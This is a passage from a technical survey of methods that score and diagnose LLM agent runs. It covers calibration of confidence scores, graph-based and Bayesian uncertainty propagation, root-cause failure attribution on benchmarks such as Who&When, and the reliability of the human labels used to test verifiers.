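With Qwen, the graph scores had the lowest calibration error on all three benchmarks. Models that state a percentage directly are badly overconfident. Even when the prompt suggested considering claims first, Qwen gave most runs on every benchmark a confidence above 0.9. The graph scores' improvement over every stated or voted confidence remained when King and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks, but their smaller advantage over the last-action method was uncertain on SWE-bench and SkillsBench.

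On SWE-bench, however, the Qwen graphs were clearly worse at ranking runs than the same model was when it just stated a percentage, with an AUROC of 0.57 compared with 0.66. The pattern was similar on runs from Claude Code, a different agent framework. The graphs cut ECE from 0.19 to 0.11 on those runs, but their AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.64 for the stated percentage.

A method can have a low ECE even if its scores don't separate successful runs from failed ones. On SWE-bench, the last-action method gave almost every run a score of about 0.69, close to the true success rate of 0.73, so its ECE was only 0.10. But its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

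The Qwen graphs spread their scores more widely, but their Brier scores, too, were about the same as a constant guess would get. They scored 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24. A verifier that gave every run its benchmark's average success rate, p, would have scored p(1 − p), which is 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25.

The constant would also have done about as well as the graphs on the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), the measure that King and colleagues use for decisions. BAS averages the gain from accepting or rejecting runs over the whole range of thresholds. Rejecting every run would score 0. A successful run with confidence c adds c, and a failed one adds c + ln(1 − c), so a failed run adds −0.19 if its confidence was 0.5 and −3.62 if it was 0.99. The Qwen graphs scored 0.37, 0.08 and 0.14, and the constant would have scored 0.38, 0.09 and 0.15. The stated percentages scored 0.27, −0.57 and −0.33, so on two of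 the benchmarks, rejecting every run would have been better than relying on them.

Finding the right constant requires labelled runs, whereas the graph method uses none. Its average confidence was 0.70, 0.39 and 0.48, very close to the true success rates. So the method seems to do well largely by estimating how often the agent succeeds on this kind of task, while giving only modest information about which runs succeed.

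The scores also depend on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the average confidence on EnterpriseOps-Gym was 0.15, far below the true success rate of 0.39. Yet its graphs ranked the runs better than Qwen's did, with an AUROC of 0.67. A threshold that works for one model's scores may be useless for another's, even if both use the same method.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

A user with some labelled runs can repair poor calibration without changing the verifier. Temperature scaling does this with one number, T:

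new score = σ(logit(c) / T)

Here logit(c) is ln(c / (1 − c)), and σ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. For example, with a T of 3, 0.95 becomes 0.73. The runs stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

King and colleagues fitted T for each method on a separate set of development runs. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the ECE of Qwen's stated percentage fell from 0.49 to 0.16, and the graphs' ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.07. The graphs still did better, but by a much smaller margin. On SWE-bench, the correction slightly raised the graphs' ECE, from 0.09 to 0.13. The development runs included synthetic software problems but none from SWE-bench, which suggests that a correction fitted on one kind of task may not work on another.

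### Which part of the method helps?

King and colleagues ran an ablation on 495 development runs with Qwen, removing parts of the method to see what each contributed. This separates the effect of drawing the graph from that of using it to calculate a score.

| Version | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No graph: the model considers claims, then states one percentage | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| The model reads the finished graph, then states one percentage | 0.35 | 0.61 |
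| The model scores each leaf and a program multiplies | 0.10 | 0.68 |

Reading the graph hardly improved calibration and made ranking worse. Nearly all of the calibration gain came from scoring the leaves separately and multiplying the scores, but the version with no graph still ranked the runs best.

King and colleagues also compared several aggregation rules on the same graphs and leaf scores. They used 192 runs from EnterpriseOps-Gym and 187 from SWE-Smith, a collection of synthetic software-repair problems.

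| Rule | EnterpriseOps ECE | EnterpriseOps AUROC | SWE-Smith ECE | SWE-Smith AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean of all leaves | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Minimum | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Lower probability bound | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

The product was the best calibrated of these rules on both sets, but the mean and the minimum ranked the runs slightly better. A reviewer who only needs to rank runs could use the minimum, while a user with a fixed threshold would do better with the product. A rule whose parameters were learned from labelled statements had an ECE of 0.07 on SWE-Smith but 0.25 on EnterpriseOps-Gym, so learning from labels didn't consistently improve calibration.

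### Good calibration from imperfect graphs

For the product to be exact on these graphs, the leaves must all be true if and only if the agent succeeded, and they must be independent given the trace (see the previous section).

King and colleagues checked the first condition on 300 graphs, using three language models as judges. In Qwen's graphs for EnterpriseOps-Gym, the judges rated only 42–64% of the smaller claims as necessary for the claim above them. When Qwen restated a general claim for the specific task, it kept the meaning in only 14–48% of cases. These figures are rough, since the ranges reflect disagreement between the judges, but all three rated GPT-5.6 Sol as following the intended structure better than Qwen.

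Yet GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were the worse calibrated of the two. If the product worked as a probability because the graphs satisfied its assumptions, the better graphs should have given better probabilities. Errors may be cancelling out. The leaf scores are also percentages stated by a model, so they may be too high, and multiplying them, including the scores for a few unnecessary claims, lowers the combined score. With a model that gives more cautious leaf scores, the same multiplication could make the combined score too low.

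Lin and colleagues describe a similar cancellation for products of step scores. Their simplest case has two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. If both succeed on heads, each has a 0.5 chance of success, and a verifier that gives each step 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. The product is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step succeeds on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds. So the product can be the wrong probability for the run even when the verifier is perfectly calibrated on every step.

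For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the exact value is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the product is 0.81. With a correlation of 0.5, the true value is 0.855. The difference is small for one pair, but it can build up over a long run. Lin and colleagues derive a limit on how far the product can be from the truth, and in a typical 20-step case that limit exceeds 1, and so is no help, once the correlations reach about 0.13.

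They also measured the correlation in real runs. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, successful steps tended to occur together for both models tested. Beyond the first few steps, the product of the steps' success rates was always lower than the rate at which all the steps succeeded. In chains of questions without a real environment, they detected a correlation in only one of four conditions, and the evidence for it was weak. Agents that act on an environment probably show more dependence because their later steps use the results of earlier ones.

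When step successes are positively correlated, the product of their true success rates underestimates the probability that all steps succeed, while overconfident step scores raise the estimate. These two errors may cancel out on one benchmark but not on another.

The calculation also assumes that one failed step ruins the run, but agents often repeat a failed call and carry on. Claims about the final result mostly avoid this problem. For steps, Lin and colleagues mention counting a step as successful if the run can still succeed afterwards. The run then succeeds exactly when every step does. But nobody can observe during the run whether success is still possible, and estimating that is the original problem.

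Calibration can also vary with the length of the run. Lin and colleagues measured calibration at successive points in runs of up to 50 steps, using four models. Averaging over all points hid some overconfidence that appeared only late in the run. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. A user with long tasks should therefore check calibration on long runs in particular.

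### Passing uncertainty from step to step

*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, called RUPA, in which doubt about one step can raise the score of later steps. Each message, tool call and observation in the trace is a node, and arrows connect the current step to a few recent nodes. The arrows represent seven types of relation, six of which have a fixed strength.

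| Relation | The current step is linked to | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | the step just before it | 0.35 |
| Latest | the most recent observation or user instruction | 0.75 |
| Repetition | a very similar earlier action | 0.95 |
| Progression | a step that it continues | 0.65 |
| Parallel | an alternative attempt | 0.45 |
| Feedback | an observation that shows an error or came back empty | 0.85 |
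| Goal alignment | the original task | a similarity score instead |

Simple rules identify the relations from keywords. Words such as "next" and "therefore" suggest progression, "instead" suggests a parallel attempt, and "traceback" or "timeout" in an observation suggests feedback. So unlike the arrows in AgentEval, these arrows don't record which step used which output.

For each earlier node i that is linked to the current step, the program calculates a weight:

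wᵢ = ρ × rᵢ × 0.8^(age − 1)

Here rᵢ is based on the strength of the relation, age is the number of steps between the two nodes, and ρ is a reliability factor for that type of relation (not the correlation above), which Ma and colleagues estimate from unlabelled runs. The program then calculates the current step's risk R in three stages:

- G = Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ + Qᵢ) / Σ wᵢ
- H = 0.7G + 0.3m
- R = U + H

Pᵢ is the risk already stored at node i, and Qᵢ is higher when the current step has drifted from the original task. The term m is an average of all earlier risks that gives older ones less weight. U is the uncertainty of the current step alone. For the agent's own messages, it comes from how spread out the model's next-token probabilities were.

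Suppose an agent repeats a tool call from two steps earlier. The earlier call had a risk of 0.8, and the step in between had a risk of 0.2. If we leave out ρ and Q, the weights are 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 for the earlier call and 0.35 for the step in between. G is then (0.76 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2) / 1.11 = 0.61, so the repetition makes the current step look riskier than a plain average of 0.5 would.

Ma and colleagues tested RUPA with six open models on customer service, terminal tasks and general research questions. RUPA had the highest average AUROC for every model, beating the strongest competing method by 0.010 to 0.048. With MiniMax-M2.7, for example, it averaged 0.718, compared with 0.694 for the strongest competing method. It didn't lead in every individual test. On customer service with GPT-OSS-120B, RUPA scored 0.577 and a competing method scored 0.716.

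The arrows do seem to help. With MiniMax-M2.7, replacing the graph with random connections lowered AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, about the same as having no graph (0.678). Removing half the arrows lowered it only to 0.705.

RUPA's output, however, isn't a probability. Each step adds its own uncertainty to an average of earlier risks, so a long run's score can exceed 1. Ma and colleagues report only ranking and classification measures, not calibration error. Someone with labelled runs could fit a curve from RUPA scores to success rates, but Ma and colleagues don't try this. Longer runs may also get higher scores just because they are longer, and Lin and colleagues warn that length can distort AUROC when runs vary a lot in length.

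*GRUET* (Liang, Hu and Zhang, 2026) also uses a graph, but of the different ways the agent could have reasoned within a single turn. At each turn, the model generates 14 more chains of reasoning from the same point. The method merges steps that mean the same thing and calculates the complexity of the resulting graph, taking the model's token probabilities into account. Many diverging branches suggest that the model's uncertainty is high. The score for the run is the average over its turns, so it doesn't model how one turn depends on another.

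Across nine models and five coding benchmarks, GRUET's average AUROC was 0.755, compared with 0.584 for the best of ten other methods. Liang and colleagues left the small models out of SWE-bench because those models solved nothing there, and left the large models out of the easier benchmarks because those models solved nearly everything.

This is a much bigger gain than RUPA's, but it requires a lot of sampling. A SWE-bench run has about 40 turns, so it needs roughly 560 extra chains of reasoning. Sampling only the first turn reduces this to 14, and the average AUROC is still 0.661. But on SWE-bench Lite with the Qwen3.5 models, the first turn alone gave an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. GRUET's score, like RUPA's, can rank runs, but it hasn't been tested as a probability of success.

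### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a DAG in which each node is an uncertain event, such as "the planning step succeeded". A table gives each node's probability for every combination of its parents' outcomes. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a full set of outcomes, by the same chain rule as in the previous section. The tables can represent the dependence that the plain product ignores, but only if someone can fill them in correctly.

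*Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (Donaldson, Walker and colleagues, 2026) builds such a network for a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. One agent plans the search, a second evaluates the evidence and a third writes the answer. For the first two, uncertainty measures how much the output changes when the model generates it again. The third says whether its own answer is correct, and the network uses the probability of a "yes". The table for the overall result gives a probability of 1 if all three stages succeed and 0 otherwise. If the stages are independent, this is the product rule again.

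They used 200 questions from each of two collections and two older models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-Nano.

| Collection | Model | AUROC, answer stage alone | AUROC, whole network | ECE, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

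On StrategyQA, the network predicted failure far too often. Its Brier score was 0.48 with both models, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every answer a probability of 0.5. The planning and evaluation scores ranked StrategyQA answers slightly worse than guessing, yet either one could lower the combined score. The models got far fewer HotpotQA questions right, so frequent predictions of failure were more accurate there. Donaldson and colleagues suggest learning each stage's weight from data, which would reduce the influence of unreliable stages.

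*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) applies a similar network to agents that prepare insurance data, build a model of claims, review it and explain it. Each stage's score comes from the token probabilities of the agent's output, corrected using validation runs. In one example, most stages score around 80%, but the whole workflow scores 55% because it succeeds only if all of its parts do.

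They ran the workflow ten times with each of three small models, and then on 20 datasets deliberately damaged with missing values, false labels and similar faults. The damage hardly changed the score, which fell from 0.60 to 0.58 with Qwen2.5 7B and stayed at 0.73 with Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 had the highest score of the three models but detected problems in only 45% of the damaged datasets, while Qwen2.5 detected them in 90%. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score, 0.55, but succeeded in nine of its ten ordinary runs, more than either of the other models.

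With so few runs, these differences in success rate mean little, and the study reports no calibration error. But a score that stays the same when the input data are corrupted can't closely track the chance of a correct result. Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to write a given text, and a model can assign high probability to a wrong analysis. Custers and Aslansefat describe the network as a monitor of uncertainty, "not as a proof of output correctness".

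## Can the graph show which step caused a failure?

A low score means a run has probably failed, but it doesn't show an engineer which step to repair. That step is the root cause, the earliest failing step that explains the later failures. The later failures are propagated failures, which happen when a step receives a wrong input.

A list of failing steps doesn't show which steps failed on their own and which failed because of an earlier error. Suppose an agent auditing an expense claim misreads the receipt, then misreads the reimbursement rule, and so gets both the comparison and the decision wrong. The list shows four failures in the order they occurred. Fixing only the first would not fix the run, because the agent would still misread the rule. The graph shows that the two reading steps are independent, since no arrow connects them.

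### AgentEval's rule for assigning blame

Guo and colleagues automate this in AgentEval. Their program visits the steps in topological order, so a step's parents always have scores before the step itself does. At each step, it does the following:

1. A judge scores the step from 1 to 5.
2. If the score reaches the threshold for that type of step, the step passes.
3. If the score is too low and at least one parent also failed, the program marks the step as propagated from its lowest-scoring parent.
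4. If the score is too low and no parent failed, the program marks the step as a root cause.

The table applies this to the egg run with the single slip, using made-up scores and a threshold of 3.

| Step | Output | Local score | Label | Absolute score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 3, 4, 2 | 5 | passes | 5 | passes |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | root cause | 1 | root cause |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | passes | 1 | propagated from step 2 |
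| 4 | 16 | 5 | passes | 1 | propagated from step 3 |

Both judges' scores lead to step 2. With local scores, it is the only step that fails, so the arrows aren't needed to find it. With absolute scores, three steps fail, and following the labels back from step 4 leads to step 3 and then step 2.

The results are worse on the run with two cancelling errors, where step 3 also contains an error and gives 9. A local judge marks both steps as failing. But step 3 has a failing parent, so the program marks it as propagated, even though it contains its own error. An engineer who repaired only step 2 would get 13 − 3 = 10 eggs and an income of 20 dollars. An absolute judge misses the error in step 3 because 9 is the right number of eggs.

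So the rule suits absolute scores better than local ones. Under a strictly local standard, only a step that lacked an input it needed should be labeled "propagated". AgentEval specifies local scores for every step after planning, yet Guo and colleagues count 535 of 847 failing steps (63%) as propagated. Such a high share suggests, as the customer-service run did, that many of the scores weren't strictly local.

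### How often AgentEval blames the right step

AgentEval's root cause accuracy was 0.72 on 150 human-labelled runs. The same judge with the same rubrics but no graph reached 0.38, and a set of hand-written rules reached 0.45. Pairs of human annotators agreed on the root cause 81% of the time, which Guo and colleagues treat as the ceiling. The graph's advantage grew with run length, from 22 percentage points for runs of up to three steps to 42 for runs of six or more.

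Some of this gain may come from better scores rather than from tracing blame along the arrows. The graph also decides which earlier outputs the judge reads, which probably improves its scores, and a verifier can't blame a step it never flagged. Removing AgentEval's list of failure types lowered accuracy to 0.54, although Guo and colleagues explain that the list doesn't affect which step the algorithm blames. Their measure of accuracy therefore seems to cover more than picking the right step.

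They sort the wrong attributions into three types:

- In 41% of them, independent failures meet at one step. In the expense audit, the program would trace the wrong comparison to only one of the two misread documents.
- In 33%, the root cause is at least three steps back. A single step in between that wrongly passes is enough to break the chain.
- In 26%, the root cause scores just above the threshold. If an absolute judge gave step 2 of the egg run a 3, it would pass, and step 3 would become the root cause.

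Of the wrong answers, 72% are one arrow away from the true root cause and 91% are at most two arrows away.

Guo and colleagues also tried a version that examines all of a step's ancestors and blames the one with the lowest score. It was more accurate than the default rule (0.75 versus 0.72), but its rate of false attributions was also higher (0.14 versus 0.06). This rate must count only some of the errors, since 28% of the default rule's answers are wrong. A compromise that weights scores by confidence in the arrows had an accuracy of 0.73 and a false attribution rate of 0.09.

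The step with the lowest score may not be where the error began. An absolute judge might give step 2 of the egg run a 2, because 12 is close to 13, and step 3 a 1. A search from step 4 would then pick step 3 instead of step 2. A distant ancestor may also have made a mistake that later steps corrected. Engineers who used AgentEval said that investigating the wrong step three arrows back took more time than the extra accuracy saved, so the default rule is to check only direct parents.

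In that pilot, the median time to find a root cause was 22 minutes, compared with 4.2 hours before. The true improvement is probably smaller, because the 4.2-hour figure comes from engineers' recollections and the 22-minute figure comes from system logs that left out some of the initial investigation.

Accuracy fell on agents from outside the company, to 0.61 on τ-bench's retail tasks, 0.55 on its airline tasks and 0.52 on SWE-bench. Detection of failing steps fell less. Guo and colleagues found that the losses in accuracy were concentrated in kinds of failure missing from their list.

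### Why a blamed step is not a proven cause

A step caused a failure if the run would have succeeded had that step been right. AgentEval's algorithm doesn't test this. When one low-scoring step is upstream of another, the algorithm infers that the first led to the second, which is wrong if the second would have failed anyway. Guo and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, not formal causal inference, though they checked a small sample by correcting the outputs identified as causes.

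Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, apply this objection to any label that comes from reading a finished transcript. Such a label can't show whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers to restore the agent and its environment to the moment in question, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the same agent continue.

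Even restoring an earlier state accurately can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then continued from the copies with a fixed script in place of a model. Copies of the same state always behaved identically to each other, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the copies didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed the differences. Every continuation ended with the same final result as the original, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem.

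### Asking a model to read the log

In most research on failure attribution, a language model reads the log of a failed run, without step scores, and tries to identify the step at fault. The usual test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 runs, and people designed the system used in the other 58. Annotators marked the decisive error in each run, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

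*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that early attempts often found the exact step that caused a failure less than 10% of the time. Newer models do much better without any graph. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), Opus 5 was given the raw logs and found the exact step in 46.4% of the algorithm-generated runs and 22.4% of the hand-crafted ones. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues then changed how the log was presented but kept the same model.

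| What Opus 5 read | Exact step found, algorithm-generated runs |
|---|---|
| Raw log | 46.4% |
| Log with consecutive steps by the same agent grouped together | 48.8% |
| Grouped log with a summary of each group and arrows between groups | 52.0% |
| Graph that a model designed for each run, in a single prompt | 50.4% |
| The same graph, with tools for looking up parts of the log | 55.2% |

An arrow in these graphs means a later group reused something from an earlier one in a way connected to the failure. With the tools, the model starts from a suspicious node and moves the blame back along an arrow only if the later output in the log contains the error the arrow describes.

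The differences in this table are small. Opus 5 refused one log, so each percentage is out of 125 runs, and the whole improvement from 46.4% to 55.2% is 11 runs. The arrows also don't account for all of the improvement. With Sonnet 4, grouping the steps raised accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4% without any arrows between steps that shared information.

### What the arrows contribute

Wang and colleagues' method, CHIEF, comes closest to subtask scoring. A language model divides the run into subtasks and writes a goal and pass criteria for each. CHIEF then works backwards from the last subtask, finds those that fail their criteria, and identifies suspect steps in each. If no earlier step explains a suspect step's error, CHIEF blames that step. Otherwise, it traces the data back to the point where valid inputs first produced an invalid result. Unlike AgentEval, CHIEF does not blame a step if the agent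 later corrected the mistake.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses two graphs. The first records which earlier instructions or results each step used. The second contains suspicious steps, their sources and their effects, with each arrow labeled with an explanation of how the information was used. A model then chooses the decisive error from the steps in the second graph.

In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. Step 12 retrieved a table, step 16 compared the rankings, and step 19 answered five instead of six. The graph's arrows run 12→16→19. The table from step 12 contained *Demon Slayer*, the film missing from the count, so the error began at step 16.

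Deng and colleagues tested the effect of the arrows and their explanations by removing both from the second graph while keeping the same steps to choose from. Accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. It was 36.4% without either graph.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) reports a much smaller effect from dependency arrows alone. The experiments used Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, on four sets of failed runs. Adding the arrows changed accuracy by −0.3 to +3.5 points compared with the plain log. Accuracy rose by another 2.4 to 3.4 points on every set when Jev also checked how each step had used its main sources and whether the step had introduced, passed on or repaired an error.

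In one of their cases, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. The check matters because an arrow between the two steps would look the same if the agent had copied the answer correctly. The arrows that Deng and colleagues removed came with explanations of how each step had used its source, so the two studies may agree more than it appears from their numbers.

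The next table compares how the methods do on Who&When without being given the correct final answer. The combined figures are calculated from the two groups of runs, except for DeFA's. The last column shows how the same model did when it read the whole log at once.

| Method | Model | Algorithm-generated runs | Hand-crafted runs | All runs | Same model, whole log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF, Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.6% | 29.3% | 40% | not listed |
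| Adaptive graphs, Bakish and colleagues | Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% | 47% | 39% |
| BLADE, Guo, Long and Zhang | Jev | 54.0% | 31.0% | 47% | 42% |
| DeFA, Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | not listed | not listed | 52.7% | 17.9% |

CHIEF's published figure of 52.0% for the algorithm-generated runs is higher because the method also received the correct final answer.

DeFA has the highest score and seems to improve most on its own model, but the 17.9% is misleading because GLM-5.2 was often just one step off when it read the whole log. Its accuracy was 46.7% when answers within one step of the right one counted as correct, compared with 57.1% for DeFA. Within three steps, the figures were 68.5% and 71.7%. The graphs seem to help more with naming the exact step than with finding the right part of the run, which is a modest benefit for an engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

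Long runs remain difficult. DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of Who&When runs with 33 to 130 steps, although it did better than the methods Deng and colleagues compared it with. Its candidate steps included the annotated error in only 83.2% of all runs, so it could not choose the correct step in the others. BLADE avoids that limit by letting the model choose any step in the log.

### Known causes and disputed ones

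*Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failures with a known cause, instead of relying on annotators to find it, by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserting one error. It contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. Methods score far higher on this benchmark. DeFA reached 80.3% on 300 of its text-based runs. BLADE reached 80.9% on its Magentic-One runs, compared with 31.0% on Who&When's hand-crafted runs, which the same agent system produced.

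The graph explains little of that gap, since Jev scored 78.7% and 24.1% on the same two sets when given the plain log. A single inserted error may stand out more than the mistakes agents make on their own. Run length also matters, as BLADE's accuracy fell to 56.1% on inserted-error runs with more than seven agent steps. High scores on *Who&When Pro* are therefore weak evidence that a method can find the step that caused a naturally occurring failure in a long run.

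For ordinary failures, the labels themselves are open to dispute. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step they thought had led to the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts and 56.1% by just one. Some of the disagreement is about what the agents should have done. One expert might expect them to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

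This is far less agreement than the 81% Guo and colleagues found for AgentEval, but the tasks differed. The experts in the study by In and colleagues could mark any number of steps, and the hand-crafted runs averaged 33 steps, compared with about four to six in AgentEval's workflows. Still, another expert might have given an answer that counts as wrong on Who&When.

Some failures have no single decisive error. If the audit agent misreads both the receipt and the rule, correcting either one still leaves a wrong decision, so neither step is a decisive error by Who&When's definition. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that each failure has only one. Its graph connects errors to other errors, and the paper confirms some of the arrows by rerunning the agents with a change. Giving a model this graph helped it identify the kinds of error in a run, in most of the models and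 settings tested.

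## How do researchers test whether the verifier is right?

A verifier can misjudge an agent's steps. To measure how often it does, researchers compare its judgments with a ground truth, which is the answer they treat as correct. There are four common kinds of ground truth.

| Ground truth | How researchers get it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels on steps | people read the run and mark each step | whether the verifier agrees with people about steps | whether those people are right |
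| Planted errors | researchers put a fault into a run at a known step | whether the verifier finds that fault | whether it finds the faults agents make unprompted |
| The benchmark's success test | a program or a judge checks the final result | whether the verdict on the whole task is right | which steps were wrong |
| Repair of the blamed step | researchers correct one output and look at what follows | whether that output affected later steps | whether the error began there |

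### Human labels on steps

VeriLA and AgentEval both rely on human labels, but they treat disagreement between annotators in opposite ways.

| | VeriLA (GSM8K only) | AgentEval |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | three crowdworkers per subtask | nine domain experts |
| Steps labelled | 1,975 | 987 |
| Steps kept | 973 | 987 |
| Fleiss' kappa between annotators | 0.41 | 0.76 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. Agreement was surprisingly low for grade-school arithmetic, especially since Sung and colleagues used only workers who had passed a qualification test. Their criteria may partly explain this, because workers could agree that a number was right and still disagree about its format.

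Because agreement was low, Sung and colleagues kept only the unanimous labels, which probably removed many of the hardest subtasks. To see how much this could raise a verifier's accuracy, suppose half the subtasks are clear, with each of three annotators right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 60% of the time. If the annotators' mistakes are independent, all three agree on 86% of the clear subtasks but only 28% of the hard ones. A verifier that is right on 90% of the clear subtasks and 60% of the hard ones would be right on 75% of all subtasks but 83% of those with unanimous labels. Unanimous labels can also be wrong, as they are for 23% of the hard subtasks that remain in this example.

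The GSM8K training and test subtasks all came from the half that annotators labelled unanimously, so the classifier's accuracy there doesn't measure how well it handles subtasks that people disagreed on. For the other three datasets, the people who designed the verifier also wrote the labels used to test it. The GSM8K agreement figures aren't quite consistent. If every label was simply success or failure and annotators were unanimous on 49% of subtasks, Fleiss' kappa could be at most 0.32. The published value is 0.41, which may describe a different set of labels.

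Guo and colleagues had experts rate each step from 1 to 5, and kept the disputed steps. The majority gave 195 of the 987 steps a failing rating of 1 or 2. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.79 by ordinary kappa, and the verifier's published agreement with their majority rating was 0.84. The last column below is calculated from the paper's table of verifier ratings against human ratings.

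| Human rating | Steps | Published kappa | Verifier gave the same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (failing) | 195 | 0.76 | 84% |
| 3 (borderline) | 146 | 0.69 | 77% |
| 4 or 5 (passing) | 646 | 0.87 | 85% |
| All | 987 | 0.84 | 84% |

Ordinary kappa computed from the same counts is 0.78 over all steps, so the published 0.84 may be the rate of exact agreement or come from another formula. The 0.69 can't be an ordinary kappa against the majority rating, because every majority rating in that group is a 3, and ordinary kappa is 0 when one rater gives every step the same rating. Still, the verifier matched the experts on about five steps in six. It did worst on the borderline steps, where a difference of one point can turn a pass into a fail.

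### Comparing a verifier with people fairly

AgentEval's reported agreement with human experts (0.84) is higher than the experts' agreement with each other (0.79), but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The verifier was compared with the majority rating, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, while each expert was compared with another individual.

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with human raters on code summaries, commit messages and code readability. They held out one human rater at a time and compared that person's ratings with the median of the others', so that people and judges were both measured against a pooled rating. The best judge from each of the three original studies agreed with the pooled rating less than people did overall.

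Some judges still seemed to beat the humans on the items that people disputed most. He et al. then put a held-out human in the judge's place, and that human had the same apparent advantage on disputed code summaries. An item counts as disputed because the panel's raters disagreed about it, so their agreement is bound to look poor, while an outsider's rating played no part in choosing the item. *Beyond correlation* (2024) gives the simplest case, in which two people disagree on a yes-or-no question. A third label must match one of them, so even a coin toss agrees with people at least as well as they agree with each other.

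Test results can therefore overstate a verifier's accuracy if they exclude disputed steps or include only those steps. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found that a judge's performance closely followed the level of agreement among five annotators, who were unanimous on about a quarter of the items. Results are more informative when reported separately for each level of agreement, alongside a matched human comparison.

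AgentEval's results allow a partial version of that comparison. The verifier's agreement with individual annotators averaged 0.82, while the annotators' agreement with one another averaged 0.78. Pooling the annotators' labels can't explain this small remaining lead. The verifier may be more accurate than a typical expert, or its judgments may only tend to match the majority's.

Discussion between annotators can also hide disagreement. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in teams of agents, three expert annotators first worked alone. Their agreement on the failing step was 0.64 by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. After discussion, they agreed on every label. A verifier that disagrees with such a label may match one expert's initial answer. In and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting a set of plausible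 failing steps for each run, with a reason for each step.

Annotators may also follow instructions that another team would not accept. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 web-agent runs that another benchmark's annotators had marked as successful, and judged that 8 had failed. In one of those 8, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot.

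### Does seeing the verdict change the label?

Rosset and colleagues had outside annotators test their web-agent verifier, the Universal Verifier, in two stages. At least two annotators labelled each of 106 runs by Fara-7B, a small computer-use model. They first saw only the task, the unscored rubric and the run. They then saw the verifier's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed. The table gives kappa at each stage.

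| Comparison | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: verifier and people | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Outcome: people with each other | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Process: verifier and people | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Process: people with each other | 0.36–0.45 | 0.40 |

Before people saw the verdict, they judged process with both a yes-or-no answer and a rubric score, so there are two agreement figures for process at that stage (0.45 and 0.36, respectively). They agreed less about process than about outcome both before and after seeing the verdict.

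The paper concludes that the verifier agrees with human annotators as often as they agree with each other. This holds for process even with the annotators' first labels, but for outcome only with the labels they revised after seeing the verifier's verdict. The verifier rejected 62% of the runs that were successful according to the first labels, and 35% of those that were successful according to the revised labels.

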